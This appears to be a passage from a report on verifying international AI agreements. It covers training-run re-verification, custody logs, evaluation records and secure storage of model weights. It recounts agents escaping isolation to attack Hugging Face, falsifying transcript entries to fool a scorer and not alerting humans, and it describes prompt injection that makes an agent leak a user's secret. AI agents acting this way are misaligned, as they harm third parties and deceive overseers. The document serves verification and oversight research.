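Checking a training segment takes more computation than checking a traffic record, because it requires repeating part of the training rather than running a model on one request. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments of equal length. Checking 300 of them repeats 3% of the training, and checking 3,200 repeats 32%. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. If the Prover saved 100,000 checkpoints instead, making the segments shorter, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the run and would still have a 95% chance of detecting falsification if 1% of the segments were false. But checkpoints of large models can take up terabytes each. Even at one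 terabyte each, the Prover would have to store 100,000 terabytes until the inspection.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If the comparison detected only half of the false segments, p would in effect halve, and 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting falsification when 1% of segments are false, instead of 95%.

Random sampling is weakest when the false part is very short. Baker and colleagues give the example of a Prover who presents parts of two different runs as one continuous run. Only the segment at the join is false. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that take little compute on every segment, as well as compute-intensive re-runs of a few.

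### Why two honest runs disagree

The comparison allows a tolerance because an honest re-run may not reproduce the recorded checkpoint exactly. As with recomputed answers, the order of the additions affects the rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with three numbers: 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in one order and rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625, while swapping the last two gives 23.375. Each training update starts from the result of the one before, so such differences can build up.

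The order of additions can vary between GPU models, which have different numbers of computing units and divide the same sum differently. Memory delays can also change which part of a sum finishes first. The number of GPUs matters too, since each adds up its own share before they combine the results. Even with one agreed order, two manufacturers' chips may round intermediate results differently. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU.

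Training in very low precision, which developers use to save money, makes the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model with 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. Eighteen times as many tokens changed with MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, as with the common 16-bit format.

The Verifier has to set the tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences between honest runs, and wider for longer segments, because the differences grow over time. A false segment that stays within the tolerance will pass. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, undeclared data moved the weights clearly further than hardware noise did, so a tolerance could separate the two. Those experiments used a small model, and the gap may not be as wide for a frontier model trained in 4-bit arithmetic on thousands of chips.

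### Work on exact repetition

If re-runs matched bit for bit, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this for small models in 2024. Their method does the calculations in 64-bit precision and rounds the results to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. Two GPUs can still produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so that one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a boundary, and the auditor copies it. The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

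Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the training, builds a second Merkle tree and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two work down the trees to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then re-runs only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one to see who is wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. The auditor must still repeat the whole training run, but the judge needs very little computing, so the role could suit a neutral body with a small budget.

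Other researchers have tried to prevent the differences. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different hardware gives the same result. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They published its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. They also published a tool that lets anyone repeat a single step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit.

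Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different hardware. An inspectorate would often need reproducibility because, for example, a Chinese Verifier may not have the latest American chips, and an American one may have no Chinese chips to match the Prover's. To achieve it, the RepOps library sometimes has to limit all chips to what the least capable one can do. Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.

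Rhyner and colleagues report that the *OPEN-1B* method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. Their own system, CertiSum, is much faster because it does not require additions to happen in a fixed order. A sum that needs no rounding comes out the same in any order, and sums of 4-bit products often fit into the chip's 32-bit format without rounding. CertiSum uses little computation to check whether a sum is guaranteed to fit, and uses a slower exact method where it is not. In runs of 200 steps, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. Exactness added 12% to 61% to the time per step for larger inputs and 15% to 77% for smaller ones. However, these runs were very short, and the method is specific to the 4-bit MXFP4 format.

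Repeating a run on the same kind of machine adds far less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2% for one widely used training system, provided the configuration stays the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Cankaya and colleagues add that DeepSeek published the core routines and that the slowdown is "supposedly minimal". A Verifier without the right GPUs might eventually use software that imitates them. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the results of Nvidia's matrix units bit for bit on ordinary processors.

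Exact repetition has progressed from models with about 100 million weights to a complete training run of a model with 1.6 billion, and DeepSeek's work suggests that determinism on fixed hardware is already practical for frontier models. No one has yet demonstrated exact repetition across different manufacturers' hardware at that scale. These methods must be in place before training begins, so an agreement that relied on them would have to require suitable software in advance. Inspectors would still need to allow some mismatch when repeating the training of older models.

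Special hardware might make some re-runs unnecessary by recording the training as it happens. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip measures the software on the machine and signs a record that links hashes of the code and data to the resulting weights. The prototype covers only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and no third party had audited it. As with an enclave, the Verifier would also have to trust a chip in the Prover's possession.

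### False transcripts that survive a re-run

A Prover still has one way to cheat even when the re-run matches exactly. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and colleagues, call a transcript faithful if running it produces the recorded results, and unique if, in practice, nobody could have produced a faithful transcript without doing the declared training. Shavit gives a trivial example of a transcript that is faithful but not unique. A Prover could claim that the weights in a snapshot were the random starting values and that no training had taken place yet. There would then be no training segment to re-run that could contradict the claim.

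Researchers soon showed that the early proof-of-learning checks could accept false transcripts. In response, later schemes restricted what counts as a valid training run and added tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment.

Choi and colleagues call their version proof of training data. Its main restriction takes the choice of starting weights and data order away from the Prover. Both must come from a seed calculated from the data:

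s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data, and ∘ means joining values end to end. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. A public formula turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the Prover later alters one character in a document, the seed changes, and so does the whole data order. The recorded checkpoints will then fit the new order no better than a random one, which the Verifier can test statistically.

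That test is possible because a language model briefly does better on text it has just been trained on than on comparable new text. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M = average loss on held-out text − loss on the text in question

where loss is a number that shows how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is text that the Prover had to leave out of training. A high M suggests that the model has recently trained on the text. If the transcript is honest, M should be highest for each batch of data at the checkpoint saved immediately afterwards, and should then fade.

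Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The expected pattern appeared in GPT-2 and also in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It was weaker towards the end of training, when updates become smaller. They then falsified their own transcripts in four ways.

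| Falsification | Result of the memory test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two different runs after the ninth checkpoint | Traces of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join | The weights jumped at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The usual pattern was missing | The loss curve could look normal |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Even small omissions stood out from honest training | A re-run could confirm the omission |
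| Adding undeclared data to one segment | No visible difference | The weights moved unusually far, and a re-run confirmed the addition |

The test gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the Prover skipped. The Verifier measures how much M rose for each text over the segment and finds the value below which a tenth of the held-out texts fall. About a tenth of any skipped texts should also fall below that value, because the model did not train on them either. If only 2% of the declared texts fall below it, the Prover can have skipped at most about a fifth of the declared texts.

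With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as training. Re-running segments takes additional computing, but the Verifier can limit this to segments that look suspicious and a few chosen at random.

The last falsification in the table is the most troublesome for an arms control agreement, because a Verifier cannot test for traces of data it does not know about. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape their tests. How much this matters depends on the rule. Hiding 1% of the data gains a Prover very little under a limit on total computing, but that 1% could be the whole violation under a ban on training with, say, data about dangerous pathogens. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection to all statistical checks, since a few data points are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They propose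 having many volunteers each certify individual steps until they have covered the entire run. This can catch a single altered step, but the volunteers together repeat all of the training, so the method divides the computation among them without reducing the total. It also depends on everything about the model being public.

### Further tests of consistency

Baker and colleagues list additional constraints that a transcript could be required to satisfy. These are meant to make constructing a false transcript harder than training honestly.

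The Verifier could require a re-run to reproduce intermediate results, such as the updates calculated at each step, as well as the final weights. It could also require the transcript to match values that chips or network taps had already logged, and to show that certain results existed by a certain date. Other checks could test whether the training behaved normally. Performance should improve with the amount of computing roughly as established scaling laws predict, and the weights should not change abruptly between checkpoints. Limiting the Prover's spare computing would also help, since constructing a false transcript may take a lot of computation.

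The Verifier needs to inspect the training code separately because a re-run executes whatever code the Prover supplies. That code could copy ready-made weights from a data file and only appear to train. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only code structured like ordinary training, in which each new set of weights equals the old set plus a simple function of the calculated updates. They mention capping that function at 10,000 characters, which would leave little room to hide anything. The Verifier could also replace the part that calculates the updates with a version known to be correct.

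Baker and colleagues do not claim that these constraints are sufficient, and they say it is unclear which combination would be. New methods of cheating may appear, but the Verifier has some advantage because the Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows all the tests. Shavit compares this to the IAEA, which does not disclose all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. The parties could also store transcripts securely and re-examine them when better tests exist, much as the OPCW keeps portions of a sample in reserve. A Prover planning a violation that would take years to bring any benefit would then have to worry about future tests as well as present ones.

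Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model learns from the ratings. The data do not exist when training starts, so the Prover cannot commit to them in advance or derive their order from a seed. If the data arrive in large batches, the Prover can commit to each batch before training on it, but this does not show where the batch came from. Reproducing the model's answers exactly might help more, because a Verifier that could do so from a checkpoint and a seed would not have to accept the data as given. No one has yet shown that this works as an inspection method.

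### Training that nobody declared

Re-running a transcript tests only the training that the transcript describes, so a developer could submit an accurate record of one model and omit another. Similarly, a re-run shows that the declared text produced the declared weights, but not whether an undeclared model wrote that text.

To look for missing runs, the Verifier has to compare the declared work with the capacity of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe registries in which data centres record what their chips do. The Verifier re-runs some of the entries to test their accuracy and then works out whether enough chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues estimate the time that the declared work explains as

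chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the run took about 6.9 million chip-hours. The Verifier does not know the true figure and assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as a common level for training. On that assumption the run explains only 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.4 million would be enough for a secret run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter the size of the declared one.

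An honest but inefficient developer would therefore look suspicious. If the Verifier assumed a lower utilisation to avoid this, an efficient developer could use the unaccounted computing capacity for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, and comparing the chips' power use with what the declared work should require. The Verifier also has to watch for exaggerated declarations. A Prover could claim to have run a computation twice when it ran it only once, and a re-run would confirm the result both times. The Verifier would have to look for near-identical entries in the registry and ask why the developer needed them.

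This accounting covers only chips the Verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart consider secret data centres hard to detect and would rather track chips from the factory onwards, because few plants can make them.

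## What would a custody record for digital files contain?

Chip snapshots, traffic hashes and training transcripts are files that pass from the developer to the Verifier, and often on to a verification facility. If the developer later disputes the result, the Verifier has to show that its analysts tested the same file it received. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has written a specification for a similar problem, handling evidence from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) incidents. CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024) recommends recording who holds the evidence, when and where it changes hands, the details of the transport package and the status of each transfer point.

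Most lines on a sample form have a digital counterpart, but some of them work differently.

| On the sample form | In a record for files | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample number | A number for each copy, plus the file's hash | All exact copies have the same hash, so the hash cannot tell them apart |
| Seal number | The hash, recomputed at each handover | A match shows that the contents are intact, but not that nobody read them |
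| Volume or weight | File size and format | Testing does not use the file up |
| Place, time and method of sampling | The machine and process that produced the file, and when | The Verifier may have only the developer's word for these |
| Signatures at each handover | Digital signatures from both sides | Software can check them automatically |
| Return of unused material | Deletion of the copy | Nobody can weigh what is left |

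The seal number has the least exact digital equivalent, the file's hash. A laboratory can see from a broken seal that somebody opened the jar, but opening and copying a file doesn't change its hash. A custody record for files therefore has to list every time somebody opened the file, as well as every transfer.

### Three linked entries

A custody log is itself a file, and whoever keeps it could edit it. Linking the entries makes such edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

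hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∘ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the text of entry number i, and H and ∘ again stand for hashing and joining. The log below follows one checkpoint for three days. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:10. Developer gives checkpoint 41 (file hash 7c1e) to inspector A | none | b82f |
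| 2 | 3 March, 15:40. Inspector A delivers checkpoint 41 (7c1e) to the verification facility | b82f | 19d4 |
| 3 | 5 March, 11:00. Technician B opens checkpoint 41 (7c1e) for testing | 19d4 | e6a0 |

Suppose someone later changes 15:40 to 09:40 to hide that the inspector had the file for six and a half hours. The hash of entry 2 is then no longer 19d4, but entry 3 still contains 19d4, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The forger could rewrite entry 3 to match, but that would change the final hash, e6a0. If the developer wrote down e6a0 on 5 March, comparing it with the new final hash would reveal the change.

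The last hash therefore commits its author to the whole log, so the two sides can protect a log of any length by exchanging that one short value each day. Without the exchange, the chain offers little protection, because a party with the only copy can rebuild every entry in seconds. It can also delete the last few entries, since a shortened chain is still valid.

### Signatures, timestamps and witnesses

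A digital signature shows who wrote an entry, which the chain alone does not. The author creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signatures therefore expose entries written in somebody else's name and make it hard for authors to disown their own entries later, unless they can plausibly claim that somebody stole the key.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype in which both sides sign the record throughout the audit. An AI auditor runs in an enclave and answers a Verifier's true-or-false questions about files that the Prover keeps private. The Prover first deposits a list of the files and their hashes, and the auditor stops if a file does not match the list. Both sides add every request and reply to a hash chain and sign the running hash, so neither can later claim that the auditor saw something else. The Prover also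 signs each verdict to acknowledge the evidence it showed and the conclusion the auditor reached. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers.

The chain is useful even if the Prover cheats. A dishonest Prover could plant instructions in a file telling the auditor to ignore errors, and Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading them. But the chain includes that file's hash, so the Prover cannot deny having supplied it.

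In Rowstron's design, the Prover's own clock supplies the start time of each session, so a Prover could backdate a session. An independent timestamping service would expose this. It receives only the hash of an entry, adds the current time and signs the two together, which shows that the entry existed by then. To show that an entry is no older than its stated time, the author can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number the Verifier has just chosen.

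A log's operator can also show different people different versions. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In a split view, the operator keeps two valid logs and shows each reader whichever one suits the operator. In a rollback, the operator presents an old version that lacks the latest entries. Every signature and link is correct in both cases, so a reader with only one version can't detect either. To detect them, readers have to compare their versions, or independent witnesses have to record the latest hash at regular intervals. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates. Under a bilateral agreement, each government and a neutral state could run a witness without seeing the files.

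### What digital forensics already requires

Police and courts have dealt with copied files for decades, and the main international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). BSI, the British standards body, lists its edition as current but under review. The standard defines a digital evidence copy as the data and a means of verifying it, in practice usually a hash. It has a section on chain of custody and an annex on the minimum documents for transferring evidence.

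The standard also requires investigators to make their work auditable and justify their choices. Their results must be repeatable with the same tools and reproducible with different ones, which is close to the distinction Donaghy and colleagues draw between determinism and reproducibility in training. Trackr.Live, an unofficial reference site, reports that ISO/IEC 27037 and several American guides also share the principle that investigators should create and preserve a record of every process they apply to the evidence.

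Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party authenticate copied data with a certificate from a qualified person instead of live testimony. The committee that drafted the rule explained that experts ordinarily authenticate a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. It added that the other side may still dispute who put the data on the original device.

These rules would cover much of the handling of a weights file or a training transcript. But ISO/IEC 27037 deals with devices such as hard drives, phones and cameras, and does not cover analysing the evidence. An inspector could follow it perfectly when copying a spreadsheet of test scores and still have no way to check whether the scores were right.

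### What makes an evaluation score checkable

Suppose an agreement bans the release of any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt will score about 20% if it gets one attempt per task. If it gets ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer could therefore honestly report 20% and a foreign evaluator 89%. Unless both recorded the number of attempts, nobody could tell whether their results conflict.

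Other missing details cause similar problems.

| Item | What to record | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights; which safety filters were on | A different score on repetition may come from a different model |
| System prompt | Full text of the operator's standing instructions to the model | An instruction to refuse certain tasks could hide an ability |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed, number of attempts | Nobody can separate luck from ability |
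| Tools | Programs, internet access, limits on time and computing | A failure may reflect a missing tool, and a success may be an answer found online |
| Evaluation code | Exact tasks and the program that scored them | The same answers can earn different scores |
| Hardware | Chip type and versions of the software that runs the model | Rounding differences can look like a substituted model |

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a mismatch in the scoring code for ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into a target program by using one specified flaw. Agents that had read the ExploitGym paper expected the scorer to check whether they had used that flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's version did not include the check, so an agent could have earned full marks by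 cheating.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so an honest model could score at most 60–70% with the check in place, while a cheating model could reach 100% without it. A reader who knew only the benchmark's name and a score of 60% could not tell whether the model was extremely capable or had cheated.

### When the party under suspicion writes the log

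A log with intact links, valid signatures and independent timestamps may still be misleading, because a developer could run an evaluation ten times and log only the least alarming result. An agreement could make this harder by requiring the developer to log each evaluation before it starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. The developer could still run tests without logging them, and the Verifier would need network taps or an account of chip use to detect them.

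Records from AI agents are even harder to trust because the agent's own system writes them. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) considers a signed, hash-linked record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. If the operator swaps the model for a cheaper one or disables a safety filter, the record can be complete and correctly signed but still wrong.

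Sokolov's partial remedy uses a server's security chip, as Aguirre and Millet's prototype does. Software can add to the chip's registers but not overwrite them, because each new value is the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. The machine adds hashes of its start-up software and of the outcome the agent reported. The chip then signs a combined hash of the registers, and an outside checker compares this with the expected value. In Sokolov's tests, the checking software accepted genuine evidence and rejected a changed outcome and a signature with one altered byte.

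The software also accepted an old piece of genuine evidence when Sokolov submitted it a second time. The checker sent a fresh random number with each request, and the chip included it in the signed statement, but the software never checked that the two numbers matched. An operator could have collected evidence while the machine was in good order and presented it again after tampering. Sokolov reported the fault and wrote a fix, after which the software rejected the old evidence. He found the same omission in the source code of a second scheme from the same project, but three schemes for other hardware did compare the numbers. All his tests used a software imitation of the chip. The method shows what outcome the agent's system reported, but that report could still be false.

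Shiina and colleagues address omissions with CORDE, a system that runs an AI agent in one enclave and the log in another. Before the agent can send a user's data to anyone else, the log's software has to confirm that it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In a demonstration, a user asked for a café's opening hours, and a malicious web page tricked the agent into sending the user's secret to an outsider. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log included the message to the outsider.

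This logging added 0.44% to the time per task on a benchmark with frequent requests to outside services. CORDE also guards against split views by letting the user check that the agent writes to the same log the user reads. However, it records only what leaves the enclave. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider avoids any misconduct that users could detect, but a government accused of breaking a treaty might be less cautious. The user would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

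### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

METR's 2026 inquiry illustrates these problems. In July, OpenAI gave ExploitGym tasks to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI released its own report on 26 August, the same day as theirs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

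Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI supplied both main sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

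#### Testing whether the records were complete

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR's investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On their second visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

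OpenAI then used a simple search to find agents that had used the board and gave METR 1,196 of their transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated the test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. It concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this, because if missing agents had written 5% of the messages, the chance of finding at most one of theirs in a sample of 100 would have been about 4%.

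An inspectorate could use the same test on any inspected party that keeps two overlapping records. But the test cannot detect an omission from both records, and here both came from OpenAI. METR noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but it relied on OpenAI's statement that they were unredacted. Hugging Face offered some outside confirmation by reporting that it had cut off access on 13 July, which agrees with the transcripts.

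#### What METR could not check

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. METR could not query the model, so it could not reproduce any of the behaviour or test how the model would have acted in other circumstances. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

The records also had gaps in time. OpenAI attested that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July and that nothing critical had happened there since 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the main board, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it and might have been able to edit it. METR thought material changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. If outside witnesses had recorded the board's latest hash each day, METR could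 have checked for them.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent had looked up the time, and checked the estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that the agents themselves had created, in which a command or an output did not match what had happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. They were meant to fool a scorer that the agents wrongly assumed would read their transcripts, and METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. A hash-linked log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when OpenAI's system recorded them.

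The transcripts were so long that METR left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR said it could not rule out that the analysis agents had been deliberately deceptive.

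#### METR's findings and their independence

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but believed it would help their peers. METR found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did.

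OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. An OPCW team doesn't depend on an invitation in this way.

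## Who should hold the duplicate when the sample is itself the dangerous item?

METR could not test the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had encrypted it and taken it out of use. The OPCW guards against this kind of problem by splitting each sample into eight portions and keeping some in reserve. If a neutral body had kept a duplicate of OpenAI's model, METR could have tried to reproduce what the agents did. But that body would also have had to secure a model that had already taken part in a break-in.

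### Files keep better than samples

In 2015 the head of the OPCW asked its Scientific Advisory Board how long stored samples remain useful. Timperley, Forman and colleagues (2018), in *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage*, report that the board could give no exact figure. The original chemical might break down within weeks or months, or last for years, depending on the chemical, the material around it and the storage conditions.

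| Item | Recommended storage | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Swab or wipe | Extract into a solvent as soon as possible | One month, then dispose of it |
| Soil, paint chips, metal fragments | −18 °C under an inert gas | Up to 6 months |
| Extract in the solvent dichloromethane | 4 °C in the dark | Up to 1 year |
| Urine or plasma | −80 °C | Up to several years |
| Pure nerve agent | −18 °C under argon | 5 to 10 years |

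Repeated testing can shorten a sample's life too. One laboratory found that solutions of chemical agents broke down faster when staff opened them every week. The board therefore recommends dividing large samples and using the small portions for repeated tests so that the rest can stay cold, a precaution that files don't need.

A decayed sample is still useful, however. Sarin reacts with moisture to form one acid and then, more slowly, another, and chemists who find these acids can work out that sarin was once there. United Nations investigators found both acids alongside sarin in soil from Ghouta, Syria, after the attack of August 2013. The board concluded that analysing a decayed sample still gives credible but less specific results.

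Digital evidence fails more abruptly. Disks wear out, but a hash reveals the damage and a second copy repairs it, so a file can last as long as somebody maintains the copies. If every copy disappears, or somebody loses the key to an encrypted one, there are no breakdown products to analyse, and the deposited hash shows only that the file existed.

### A leaked copy is permanent

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, whereas a thief who steals a few millilitres of nerve agent gets enough to kill but not the factory, raw materials or munitions of a weapons programme. Running the model takes far less equipment than training it, and the thief can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Shavit warns that people can copy existing weights undetectably, so nobody could confirm that every stolen copy was gone.

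The OPCW board recommended that the organisation's laboratory keep a collection of reference samples for future comparisons. An equivalent archive for AI would hold the frontier models of every party to the agreement in one place, so it would be worth more to a thief than any single developer's servers.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They judged the highest level unattainable at the time and expected it to take years and help from national security agencies to reach. One of their first recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Keeping duplicates as evidence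 conflicts with this advice because each one adds another site, more staff and a transfer between buildings.

The risk also grows with time. If each storage site had a hypothetical 2% chance of theft each year, a single site would have an 18% chance of at least one theft over ten years. With copies at five sites, that chance would rise to 64%.

Stealing a model requires moving little data. A model with a trillion weights fits into about two terabytes, so the ordinary 28-terabyte hard drive on which Cankaya and colleagues base their cost estimates would hold fourteen copies. An evidence store has one advantage over a commercial data centre because it has no customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculated a worst-case leak of 40 megabits per second, but this was possible only because the data centre was answering users at full capacity. If a store released just one megabyte of test results a day,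 leaking two terabytes that way would take more than 5,000 years. The greater dangers are staff who walk out with a disk and intruders who open another route, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that such intruders may include AI agents.

### Four ways to hold a duplicate

A duplicate is useful in a dispute only if somebody can still produce it, so the parties have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk that the holder will lose the duplicate or refuse to hand it over. Alteration is the easiest problem to handle, because a hash that both sides recorded at the start would expose it. The other risks depend on who has the encrypted file and who has the decryption key.

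| Arrangement | Who could lose it | Who could withhold it | Who could steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verifier holds a full copy | Nobody alone, if the inspected party keeps one too | Nobody alone | The Verifier, or anyone who breaks into its store |
| The inspected party holds the file and the Verifier holds the hash | The inspected party | The inspected party | No new thief, because there is no new copy |
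| A third party holds an encrypted copy and the inspected party holds the key | The inspected party, by losing the key and its own copy | The inspected party | Somebody who obtains both the copy and the key |
| A third party holds an encrypted copy and several parties hold shares of the key | Enough shareholders to make the key unrecoverable | Enough shareholders refusing together, or the third party | Enough shareholders working together, with access to the copy |

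Giving the Verifier a full copy is closest to the OPCW's practice and best protects against a missing file. But it hands the model to a rival government, or to an inspectorate that a rival government could infiltrate. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree to that for a leading model.

Both Shavit and Cankaya et al. leave the file with the inspected party and give the Verifier only hashes. This adds no theft risk and requires very little of the Verifier. The weakness is that the inspected party, which has the most to fear from the file, also has to produce it.

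Storing an encrypted copy with a third party, such as a neutral state, partly solves this problem. The third party can confirm that the encrypted file still exists but cannot run the model. However, somebody has to check the contents before encryption, because otherwise the developer could deposit random data and nobody would notice until a dispute. A verification facility could do this by checking the file against the hash the developer deposited earlier, then encrypting it on the spot. The facility would also record the hash of the encrypted version so that the third party can show it has kept the right file. Even then, a developer that holds the only key can refuse to hand it over.

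### How to split a key

Splitting the key prevents any one party from blocking access or opening the file alone. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The facility picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line

y = 42 + 15x

It gives one point on the line to each of three parties and then erases the key and the slope.

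| Party | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected party | 1 | 57 |
| Verifier | 2 | 72 |
| Neutral state | 3 | 87 |

If the Verifier and the neutral state combine their shares, they can calculate that the line rises by 87 − 72 = 15 per step. Going back two steps from the Verifier's point gives 72 − 30 = 42, which is the key. Either of the other two pairs can find the key the same way. The inspected party alone knows only that the line passes through 57 at x = 1, which fits a key of 42 with a slope of 15 but also a key of 10 with a slope of 47. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so no one can learn anything about the key from a single share. To require three shares, the facility uses a parabola instead of a line.

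The number of shares required determines whether theft or loss is the greater risk. In the table below, each shareholder has an independent 5% chance of having its share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it. These figures are again only illustrative.

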